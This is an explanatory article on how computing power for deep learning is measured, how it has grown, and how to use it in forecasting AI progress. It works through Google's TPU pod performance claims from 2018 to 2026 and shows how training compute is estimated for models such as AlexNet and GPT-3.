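# The growth and falling cost of computing power for deep learning, and how to forecast AI progress from it

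## What computing power is and why forecasters count it

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions controlled by millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Chatbots, image generators and coding agents run on them. Training a network takes a great deal of arithmetic, and researchers call the amount "compute". The compute behind the largest models has grown several-fold a year since about 2012, mostly because companies spend far more on it and partly because each dollar buys more. Forecasters use that growth to estimate when AI systems will be able to do things they cannot do yet.

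### What a neural network computes

Engineers call the adjustable numbers weights, or parameters, and arrange them in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results on. A toy layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, one for each pairing of an input with an output. It does six multiplications and about six additions, or about two operations per weight. Real layers do the same with tables of millions of weights. This multiplying and adding is called matrix multiplication, and it makes up nearly all of the arithmetic in a modern network.

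Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the network takes an example and produces a prediction. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. The loss is a single number that measures how far the prediction is from the right answer. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates, for each weight, how a slight change would affect the loss. The weight update then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. A large language model improves as it trains on trillions of tokens, usually in batches of a few million.

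The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because each layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one. The first calculates the effect of the layer's own weights, and the second carries the calculation back to the previous layer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the guide *How To Scale Your Model* written at Google DeepMind, counts two operations per parameter per token for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, while running the finished model takes only the two from the forward pass. The weight update adds little because it happens once per batch, not once per token.

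### An amount and a speed

One addition or multiplication of this sort is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of computation, like miles, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed, like miles per hour. People also write the speed as FLOPS, which differs from the plural FLOPs by only one capital letter, and even careful writers confuse amounts with speeds. The appendix to *AI and compute* (2018), a widely read analysis by the company OpenAI, uses "PF" for the speed of a graphics chip and then, at the end of the same calculation, for the total operations in a training run. Readers can tell which is meant by checking whether the speed has been multiplied by a length of time, which turns it into an amount.

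The same analysis measures training runs in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time.

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak performance of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at peak speed it would do roughly one petaFLOP/s-day of work each day. Real jobs fall well short of this because chips wait for data and for each other. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pre-training runs reach between 15% and 35% of peak on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. At 30% utilisation, either chip does about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP per day.

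That figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, and a chip's speed depends on the number format. A computer stores a floating-point number much as scientific notation does, with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent. The bf16 format uses 16 bits and has the same range as an ordinary 32-bit number, but it holds only two or three significant decimal digits. Neural networks work surprisingly well at this lower precision. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, so shorter formats let designers fit many more multipliers on a chip. FP8 and FP4 go further, using eight and four bits. Denain and Wu use 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the H800 in FP8, about 1.5 times its 16-bit speed. A quoted speed is therefore incomplete without its number format, and comparing one chip's FP8 speed with another's 16-bit speed makes the first look faster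 than it is.

### From a chip to a data centre

The theoretical speed of a group of chips is the sum of their individual speeds, and headlines give figures for single chips, pods, clusters and whole data centres. A pod is a group of Google's own chips, called TPUs, on a dedicated network that lets them train one model together. The best-known example is the TPU v3 pod, which Google rated at more than 100 petaFLOP/s in 2018. Cluster is a more general term for any set of networked chips that a single job can use. A data centre is the building or campus, including its power and cooling, and may hold several clusters doing unrelated work.

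At that size, analysts often count H100-equivalents instead of FLOP/s, meaning the number of H100 chips with the same total peak performance. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI as a whole had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, drawing on 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. That total covers research, training and inference.

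*AI and compute* argued that forecasters should track the number of operations used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because only a limited number of chips can usefully work on one model. A training run must produce one consistent set of weights, so the chips have to keep exchanging updates, and slow links leave them idle. Requests from users, by contrast, are independent of each other, so a company can spread them over any chips it has.

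Peak speed can also understate how much newer chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit compute, a measure of peak speed, had grown 2.6×.

### Final runs, experiments and inference

AI companies use their chips for final training runs, experiments and inference. A final training run produces the model that a company releases. It begins with pre-training, in which the network learns from a huge body of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then adapts the model to its uses, often by rewarding good answers. Experiments are all the computing a company does to work out how to design the final run, including running smaller trials, generating synthetic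 data and training full models that are never released. Inference is running a trained model to get answers.

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12.3% and 22.6%. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time, between jobs or after a crash.

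Inference's share of compute depends on whose chips one counts. In 2018, *AI and compute* attributed most of all neural-network compute to inference. By contrast, serving customers made up at most 27% of the $8.95 billion compute bill of Anthropic, a leading developer, for the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. An estimated $5.93 billion or more went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. That internal use is also inference, so the accounting categories do not exactly match the technical ones.

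Training and inference compute overlap, because post-training by reward makes the model generate large numbers of answers, which is inference inside a training run. "Reasoning systems", which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also use extra compute each time someone runs them. The same trained model can then do better or worse depending on how long it runs, so training compute alone no longer determines what a system can do.

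### Doubling times

The classic growth rate in computing is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a steady pace, and in 1975 he put that pace at about two years. The industry turned his observation into a target, but no physical law guarantees it. Writers often apply Moore's law to the speed or price of computers as well, though these have changed at different rates. The doubling of transistor counts has slowed, which is one reason companies began to design chips solely for neural networks.

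Some sources give growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. To convert, suppose a quantity grows by a factor g each year. After t months it has grown by g^(t/12). Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

If compute grows 5× a year, its doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln 5, or about 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives both figures for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. Some charts instead show growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor g.

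| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41× (a two-year doubling) | 24 months | 0.15 |
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 |

Small differences in the first column become large over time. Growth of 5× a year multiplies a quantity by 3,125 over five years, while 4× a year multiplies it by 1,024, so a forecaster who rounds 5 down to 4 underestimates the result by a factor of about three.

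### The argument from compute to capability

*AI and compute* lists better algorithms, data, and the compute available for training as three drivers of AI progress, and calls compute "unusually quantifiable" compared with the other two. There is no good unit for measuring ideas, and a trillion tokens of one text can be more useful than a trillion of another. Evidence of chip purchases and use appears in sales figures, electricity contracts and stock-market filings, even when a company keeps its methods secret. But the easiest driver to count may not be the most important, so the case for counting compute also needs evidence that more of it makes models better.

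Much of that evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's loss to its size, its data and its training compute. A basic version, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α), where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are fitted constants. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a version without the floor and found an exponent α of about 0.05 for well-allocated compute. At that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The decline was strikingly regular over many orders of magnitude. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, add that such laws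 hold within one family of network designs, and that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law.

With that in hand, the forecasting argument has three links:

1. Dollars spent × operations per dollar = compute.
2. Compute and better methods together produce capability.
3. Capability reaches some threshold at some date.

Compute is, nearly by definition, spending multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. If spending triples in a year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, compute grows 4.2-fold. The hard part is estimating spending and prices, how much goes to final training runs, and how long investors will keep paying.

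Predicting capability from compute is harder, partly because methods matter as well as quantity. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes Chinchilla, a model that used the same compute as the earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, though a count of operations would have ranked them as equals. Scaling laws also predict loss, rather than abilities such as writing a working program. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that, more often than not, performance on a particular task follows no predictable scaling law. On some tasks it improves suddenly, on some it shows no trend, and on some it gets worse for a while. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure as low as 39% for the share of tasks that scale reliably.

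That is a serious weakness, though some link between loss and ability remains. Lourie and colleagues also point to evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. On that view, a lower loss does bring new abilities, but it is hard to predict which ones. According to Epoch AI, training with more compute, power and data has consistently produced better systems.

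To predict a date, a forecaster must also guess how much compute the threshold needs and how fast compute will grow. The faster compute grows, the less an error in the first guess shifts the date. If the forecaster sets the requirement ten times too low and compute grows 5× a year, the predicted date will be too early by ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4 years. If compute grows only 1.5× a year, the same error makes the date about 5.7 years too early.

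## Reading a hardware claim: the 100-petaFLOPS TPU v3 pod

On 8 May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a third generation of TPU at the company's I/O developer conference. The chips ran so hot that Google had to bring liquid cooling into its data centres for the first time. Pichai said Google was building them into "giant pods", each eight times as powerful as the previous year's and "well over 100 petaflops". He gave almost no other technical detail, and Google did not say how many chips a pod held or how fast each one was. HPCwire's *Google I/O 2018* (2018) printed the petaflops figure with an editor's note, "of unspecified precision", and Data Center Dynamics pointed out that Google had not shared the benchmark behind it.

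The 100 petaFLOP/s figure turned out to be the pod's peak speed in bf16, a 16-bit number format. The original claim didn't specify the format, which matters because TPU v3 multiplies matrices at least eight times faster in 16-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. A pod that reached 100 petaFLOP/s in 32 bits would have been far more powerful. Without a benchmark, nobody outside Google could tell whether any program had actually run at that speed.

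### How the press filled the gaps

Reporters had the specification of the previous pod and some photographs. In 2017 Google had rated a TPU v2 "device" at up to 180 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second) and put 64 devices in a pod, for 11.5 petaFLOP/s. Eight times that is 92 petaFLOP/s, which falls short of Google's claim of well over 100. The Register's *Meet TPU 3.0* did the same calculation, accepted 92 as "about 100" and called the whole thing rather nebulous. The Next Platform, a trade publication, thought Google's marketing staff would have claimed a factor of nine if they could, and concluded that something was wrong with the maths.

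The photographs showed twice as many racks as before and twice as many boards in each rack. That made four times as many chips, so each chip had to be twice as fast to account for the rest of the claimed gain. From this, Feldman (2018), in *Google Offers Glimpse of Third-Generation TPU Processor*, estimated that the new four-chip board ran at a little over 360 teraFLOP/s. The Next Platform guessed that Google had doubled the number of matrix units on each chip and kept the speed of each unit the same. It was right about the doubling but wrong about the speed, because Google had also raised the clock rate. It also guessed incorrectly that Google had moved to a smaller manufacturing process and added a dimension to the network.

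Some of the confusion came from what counts as one TPU. Data Center Dynamics reported that the TPU v2 pod had 64 chips, but it had 64 devices of four chips each. Google's cloud service later labelled TPU v3 machines by their number of cores. Each chip has two cores, so a full pod of 1,024 chips is called "v3-2048", while some press reports describe it as 256 devices. Multiplying the speed of a device by the number of chips gives a total four times too high.

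### Rebuilding the figure

Google later published the missing numbers. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists a peak of 123 teraFLOP/s per chip in bf16 and 1,024 chips per pod:

1,024 × 123 teraFLOP/s ≈ 126 petaFLOP/s

For TPU v2, Jouppi (2021) gives 46 teraFLOP/s per chip and at most 256 chips:

256 × 46 teraFLOP/s ≈ 11.8 petaFLOP/s

Google's 11.5 comes from rounding the four-chip device down to 180 teraFLOP/s. The new pod's theoretical speed was therefore about 10.7 times as high, with 4 times the chips and 2.7 times the speed per chip. Pichai's "eight times" was too low. A commenter under The Next Platform's article reported hearing from Zak Stone, Google's product manager for Cloud TPUs, that eight was the lowest gain on some benchmark. That is hearsay, but it would explain why the same sentence included a measured ratio and a theoretical speed.

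The 123 teraFLOP/s comes from the chip's matrix units. Each unit is a systolic array, a grid of 128 by 128 simple multiplying circuits. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) explains that in an ordinary processor, control logic and memory access use most of the energy in a matrix multiplication. A systolic array saves most of that energy by passing numbers directly from each circuit to the next. Each circuit holds one number from the first matrix, such as a weight. On each clock tick, it receives a number from the second matrix from the circuit beside it, multiplies the two, and adds the result to a running total from the circuit above. Then it passes the incoming number sideways and the total down. The totals that leave the bottom of the grid are the entries of the matrix product, and the array has used each incoming number 128 times after fetching it once.

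When the grid is full, every cell does one multiplication and one addition per tick. A TPU v3 chip has four grids, two in each core, and a clock rate of 940 MHz:

4 grids × 128 × 128 cells × 2 operations × 940 million ticks per second ≈ 123 teraFLOP/s

TPU v2 had two grids and ran at 700 MHz, so the same calculation gives 46 teraFLOP/s. Doubling the grids and running the clock about 1.35 times as fast accounts for the whole 2.7× increase. Liquid cooling made this possible by letting each chip draw 1.6 times the power. The chip's area grew by only 6%, because the engineers had learned how to pack the parts together.

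So a peak is a number of circuits multiplied by a clock rate, and a company can calculate it without running any program. The rated peak can also change. In May 2019 SiliconANGLE (2019) put the 1,024-chip pod at 107.5 petaFLOP/s, in line with the 420 teraFLOP/s per four-chip device that Tom's Hardware reported. By the same formula, that rating implies a clock of about 800 MHz. Google either raised the clock later or started with a cautious rating.

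### The number format and the network

The cells multiply bf16 numbers and add up the products in 32 bits. Bf16 uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. The older 16-bit format, fp16, has five for the exponent and ten for the digits. Five exponent bits cover too narrow a range for training, where many of the weight updates are tiny and would round to zero, so programmers who use fp16 have to scale the loss up to keep the updates in range. Bf16 makes this scaling unnecessary. Its multipliers are also about half the size of fp16's (8² / 11² ≈ 0.53), because a multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of digits, including the leading digit that both formats leave implicit.

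Google wired the TPU v3 pod as a two-dimensional torus, a square grid with its edges joined, to carry the weight updates between chips. Each chip links directly to four neighbours. A chip on one edge links to the chip on the opposite edge, which halves the longest route across the grid. This layout suits the most common job in training, adding up the updates from all the chips and giving every chip the total, because each chip can do its part by passing partial sums to its neighbours.

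A torus works less well when every chip needs to send different data to every other chip. That traffic has to cross the middle of the network, where the capacity of a two-dimensional torus grows only with the square root of the number of chips, so quadrupling the chips only doubles the capacity. The petaFLOP/s figure does not reflect this limit, since it would be the same with no connections between the chips.

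### Peak against measured speed

Each TPU v3 chip had 2.7 times the peak speed of its predecessor, but Google's engineers measured an average gain of only about 1.8×, both on standard benchmarks and on programs that Google runs in its own products (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020, *Google’s Training Chips Revealed*).

Memory explains most of the gap, because its speed rose by only about 1.35×. A TPU v3 chip can read 900 gigabytes per second from its main memory and do 123 trillion operations per second. To keep its grids busy, it has to do about 137 operations for every byte it reads, or about 270 for every two-byte number. A program that does fewer leaves the grids idle while data loads, and extra grids do not make it faster. Gains on individual programs ranged from 1.4× to 2.3×.

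The size of the grids also affects utilisation. The engineers could have replaced every four 128 by 128 grids with one 256 by 256 grid and kept the same peak. In their simulations, the four smaller grids achieved 1.6 times the utilisation of the large one, because many matrices in real networks are too small to fill a large grid. Sixteen 64 by 64 grids would have achieved only 1.7 times the large grid's utilisation, and taken up more of the chip.

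Nvidia's V100, a rival chip from the same period, had a peak of 125 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about the same as TPU v3. The two performed about equally on standard benchmarks. On Google's own programs, however, TPU v3 averaged 1.8 times the speed of TPU v2, and the V100 only 0.4 times. Google's programmers had not adapted those programs to fp16, the V100's 16-bit format, so the programs ran in 32-bit arithmetic, which is eight times slower on that chip. The result is weak evidence about which chip was better, but it shows that a chip can run far below its advertised speed when users cannot easily adopt the format that speed depends on.

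Going from one chip to a pod brings further losses. Engineers describe these as a percentage of linear scaling, where 100% means that 1,024 chips get through the work 1,024 times as fast as one. Norrie and colleagues tested six of Google's programs on a full pod:

| Program | Share of linear scaling on 1,024 chips |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 99% |
| Translation | 99% |
| Speech recognition | 99% |
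| AlphaZero (chess, Go and shogi) | 96% |
| An unpublished Google program | 40% |
| RankBrain (ranking search results) | 14% |

At 14%, a pod of 1,024 chips does the work of about 143 chips. RankBrain and the unpublished program depend on embeddings, which are large tables that turn items such as words into lists of numbers. The tables are spread over many chips, so looking up entries takes a lot of communication between them but very little arithmetic. A newer version of the unpublished program reached 67%, which suggests that some of the loss came from the software.

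A program can scale well and still run far below peak, because scaling is measured relative to a single chip, which may itself be mostly idle. AlphaZero reached 70% of peak on a TPU v3 pod, or just under 90 petaFLOP/s, which is excellent for a real program but still below the announced 100 petaFLOP/s. Later, Google's language model PaLM sustained 57.8% of peak over 50 days of training on TPU v4.

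Even a measured result depends on the rules of the test. One group of researchers reached 77% of linear scaling when training ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on 1,024 TPU v3 chips. Google's entry in MLPerf, an industry contest for training speed, reached 52% with the same network and number of chips. MLPerf counts the time spent testing the network on images held back from training, and it requires a test after every four passes through the data. Most researchers leave testing out of their timings, and hardly anyone would test that often in practice. Nvidia's MLPerf entry reached 41% on 1,536 V100 chips, and comparing it with Google's 77% instead of the 52% would have made the gap look more than three times as wide.

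*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) argues that peak speed is a poor guide to performance. Nvidia's A100 has 1.13 times the peak of a TPU v4 chip, yet TPU v4 was 1.15 to 1.67 times as fast in MLPerf with the same number of chips. TPU v4's peak was only 10% higher than that of a chip from the British company Graphcore, but it was more than four times as fast on two of the tests. These are Google employees comparing Google's chip with its competitors, and each company chooses which systems it enters in MLPerf. But they also found a reason to distrust the A100's peak figure. Nvidia calculates it at the chip's highest clock rate, 1,410 MHz, while power limits held the average to 1,280 MHz in their test. At that rate the peak falls from 312 teraFLOP/s to about 283, close to TPU v4's 275.

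### Why a supercomputer ranking misleads

At more than 100 petaFLOP/s, the pod seemed to be among the fastest computers in the world. When Google began renting out whole pods in 2019, Stone compared a v3 pod with a top-five supercomputer in *Google’s scalable supercomputers for machine learning, Cloud TPU Pods*, adding in brackets that the pod worked at lower precision. Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud* likened it to China's Tianhe-2A, then fourth in the world, with a theoretical peak of just over 100 petaFLOP/s.

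The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by their measured speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Peak and measured speeds differ a lot here too. The Next Platform (2018) reported that Sierra, third on the June 2018 list, had a peak of 119.2 petaFLOP/s and reached 71.6 on Linpack, or 60%. On paper the TPU v3 pod was a little faster than Sierra, but its figure was for 16-bit numbers. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits and a bf16 number has eight, so by the square rule a 64-bit multiplier is roughly 44 times the size. Neural networks don't need the extra digits that physicists and engineers often need to simulate weather or weapons.

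Google made a bolder comparison in 2025, when it announced Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU. The announcement, *Ironwood*, put a full pod at 42.5 exaFLOP/s, "more than 24x" the 1.7 exaFLOP/s of El Capitan, the top supercomputer. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* (2025) noted that the pod's figure was for 8-bit numbers and El Capitan's for 64-bit. A crude correction is to multiply each speed by the number of bits per number, which cuts the factor of 24 to about 3. The corrected ratio still compares Ironwood's theoretical peak with El Capitan's measured Linpack speed, and it ignores that El Capitan's chips run much faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit.

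### From TPU v4 to TPU 8t

Google has kept making pods larger and chips faster, while the number format used for the advertised peak has shrunk from 16 bits to 4. The last column of this table converts each pod's peak to 16-bit terms by multiplying it by the number of bits in its format and dividing by 16.

| Pod | Announced | Chips | Peak per chip (teraFLOP/s) | Format | Pod peak (exaFLOP/s) | In 16-bit terms (exaFLOP/s) |
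|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 256 | 46 | bf16 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 1,024 | 123 | bf16 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 4,096 | 275 | bf16 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 8,960 | 459 | bf16 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 9,216 | 4,614 | FP8 | 42.5 | 21.3 |
| TPU 8t | 2026 | 9,600 | 12,600 | FP4 | 121 | 30 |

TPU v4 turned more of its added peak speed into real speed than TPU v3 had. Its chips had 2.2 times the peak of TPU v3's and ran Google's programs 2.1 times as fast, helped by a large new on-chip memory. Google also changed the network to a three-dimensional torus, which can carry more data between its two halves, and connected the racks with optical switches that use tiny mirrors to redirect light around broken machines.

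Few users ever had a whole TPU v4 pod to themselves, so ordinary training jobs did not get its full combined speed of 1.1 exaFLOP/s. Google's software divided the pods into slices, whose sizes Jouppi and colleagues recorded on one day in November 2022. Slices of 2,048 chips or more made up 8% of the total, and slices of fewer than 64 chips made up 29%. The largest common slice had 3,072 chips, because there is nearly always a broken machine among 4,096.

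A headline figure can also be the total for several pods. insideHPC's *Google Cloud Says TPU-Powered Machine Learning Hub Delivers 9 Exaflops Aggregate Power* (2022) covers what Google called the world's largest public machine-learning hub. Its 9 exaFLOP/s is the total for about eight pods of 1.1 exaFLOP/s, each with its own dedicated network.

The same pod may have more than one advertised speed. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* rates the v5p pod at 4.11 exaFLOP/s in bf16, or 8.22 in INT8. INT8 is an integer format useful for inference, so the second figure doesn't count floating-point operations. The article also criticizes Google for often comparing Ironwood with Trillium, a chip released between v5p and Ironwood. A Trillium chip is twice as fast as a v5p chip, but according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, Trillium pods have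 only 256 chips. A Trillium pod therefore peaks at about 0.24 exaFLOP/s, so far below the older v5p pod that almost any successor would look like a huge advance over it.

Google announced TPU 8t, its current chip for training, in April 2026. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, reports that a pod of 9,600 chips reaches 121 exaFLOP/s, "nearly 3x" the performance of an Ironwood pod. As in 2018, the text of the announcement leaves out the number format. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), a more technical post, gives 12.6 petaFLOP/s per chip in FP4, which comes to 121 exaFLOP/s for 9,600 chips. The Ironwood pod's 42.5 exaFLOP/s was in FP8. Gupta and Mugazambi add that running in FP4 doubles the speed of the matrix units, so in FP8 the new pod should reach about 60 exaFLOP/s, or 1.4 times an Ironwood pod. The "nearly 3x" is therefore fair only for work that runs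 well in FP4.

The November 2026 additions to the TPU line do not seem to change this for training. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* describes TPU 8tx as a version with different host processors, the ordinary chips that feed data to the TPUs.

### Comparing 2018 with 2026

As advertised, the TPU 8t pod is 121 exaFLOP/s ÷ 126 petaFLOP/s, or about 960 times as fast as the v3 pod. The announcements are 7.96 years apart, which gives

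doubling time = 7.96 × ln 2 / ln 960 ≈ 0.8 years

But each operation in 2026 uses 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Scaling the 960-fold increase by bit width gives 960 × 4/16 = 240, and a doubling time of 7.96 × ln 2 / ln 240, or about 1.0 years.

The adjustment assumes that a chip runs twice as fast each time the numbers get half as long. Ironwood fits this exactly, at 2,307 teraFLOP/s in bf16 and 4,614 in FP8. If TPU 8t does too, it reaches about 3,150 teraFLOP/s in bf16, and the new pod would run a program written for the old one 240 times as fast if arithmetic speed were the only limit. Other chips fit less well. TPU v5p gains no speed from FP8, and the H800's FP8 speed in the previous section was only about 1.5 times its 16-bit speed.

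Which ratio to use depends on how well short number formats work for training. All 960× would count as progress if developers could train a model entirely in FP4 without making it worse, but only 240× would be useful if they needed 16 bits throughout. Real training runs mix formats, using more bits for the steps that need them, so the useful gain is probably somewhere in between. A forecaster who extends the 0.8-year doubling time also assumes that formats will keep shrinking, and there is not much room left below four bits.

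The gain also splits into more chips and faster chips:

| | As advertised | Adjusted for bit width |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per pod | 9.4× | 9.4× |
| Faster chips | 102× | 26× |
| Whole pod | 960× | 240× |

The factors multiply, so logarithms are the way to compare their contributions. Extra chips supplied about a third of the advertised growth and two fifths of the adjusted growth. After the adjustment, speed per chip doubled roughly every 1.7 years. "Chip" is also a loose unit, since a modern one may combine several pieces of silicon in one package and draw much more power than its predecessor.

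Nearly all the growth in chips per pod came early. Google quadrupled the count in 2018, quadrupled it again with TPU v4 and slightly more than doubled it with v5p. Between v5p and TPU 8t it rose just 7%. If the early trend had continued, pods would have hundreds of thousands of chips by now.

Machines of that size exist, but Google no longer calls them pods. Gupta and Mugazambi describe a network that links 134,000 TPU 8t chips, with a combined peak of about 1,700 exaFLOP/s in FP4, and software that can spread one training run over more than a million chips. Connections between pods are slower than those inside them, so how well a single run can use such a machine depends on how the run's designers divide the work. The pod is no longer a good measure of Google's largest training machine, as it was in 2018.

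### A checklist for hardware claims

1. Find out what the figure covers: a chip, a board, a pod, a group of pods or a company's whole fleet. Then multiply the number of chips by the speed of each. If the answer does not match the headline, one of the numbers means something else.
2. Look for the number format, in the technical documents if the announcement leaves it out. Before comparing two machines, put both in the same format or scale by bit width.
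3. Assume that the figure is a theoretical peak unless the source names the program that ran at that speed. For a measured figure, check what the timing includes.
4. For any claim of "N times faster", identify the older machine, and check whether N refers to one chip or the whole system.
5. Ask how much of the machine one training run can use, given its network and the share of chips that are broken or busy with other jobs.
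6. Note whether the date is for the announcement or for working hardware. Google had TPU v4 running in 2020, a year before it announced the chip, but announced TPU 8t months before customers could use it.

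## Estimating the compute used to train a model

Developers rarely publish the number of operations in a training run, so forecasters usually have to estimate it. The appendix to *AI and compute* describes two methods. The first is to count the operations that the training procedure requires. The second is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and an assumed utilisation.

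### AlexNet both ways

AlexNet is the image-recognition network that won a major contest in 2012 and set off the current boom in deep learning. Its forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, each made up of one multiplication and one addition. Its creators had 1.2 million training images and went through them 90 times. The forward and backward passes together take three times as many operations as the forward pass alone, so the count is

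1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI, presumably working from less rounded inputs, got 4.7 × 10^17, or 0.0054 petaFLOP/s-days.

For the hardware method, the AlexNet paper reports five to six days of training on two Nvidia GTX 580 chips, each with a peak of 1.58 teraFLOP/s. OpenAI took the middle of that range and assumed 33% utilisation:

2 chips × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

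That is 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days, 7% more than the count. The close match is partly luck, because the 33% utilisation figure was a rule of thumb from OpenAI's own experience. When both sets of inputs are available, it is better to divide the counted operations by the number the chips could have done at peak speed, which gives the real utilisation, here about 31%.

### Where the two methods disagree

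*AI and compute* gives both figures for five models, in petaFLOP/s-days:

| Model | Counting operations | Hardware and time | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

Neural Architecture Search, a Google program that designed networks by training 12,800 candidates, has the widest gap between the two estimates. The operation count assumes 10 billion multiply-adds per image for every candidate, though their designs differed. The hardware estimate assumes that 800 chips ran at 33% of peak for 28 days. The estimates would agree if the chips had run at 24% of peak, or if the average candidate had needed 14 billion multiply-adds per image, and either is plausible.

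OpenAI assumed 50% utilisation for DeepSpeech2, presumably because it knew more about that training run, and this brought the hardware estimate closer to the operation count. At the usual 33%, the hardware estimate would have been 0.16, about half the operation count. OpenAI aimed only to be accurate to within a factor of two or three.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, recommends counting operations where possible. The main reason to do so is utilisation, because published rates for large language models vary a lot. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Assuming 33% for both would overestimate GPT-3's training compute by a factor of about 1.3 and underestimate LaMDA's by a factor of about 1.7.

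A missing number format can cause a larger error. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train (a V100-day is one V100 chip running for one day), but did not give the format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The V100 is eight times slower in 32-bit arithmetic, so the estimate for a run in that format would have been only 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP.

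Some papers and software tools count a multiply-add as one operation, while chip makers count it as two. Mixing the conventions makes the compute estimate wrong by a factor of two.

### The rule for language models

For language models the count reduces to a short formula. Each parameter takes part in two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which makes six, as Kaplan and colleagues reckoned. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

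C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, applies this to a model with 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

6 × 174.6 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days, or more than 600,000 AlexNets.

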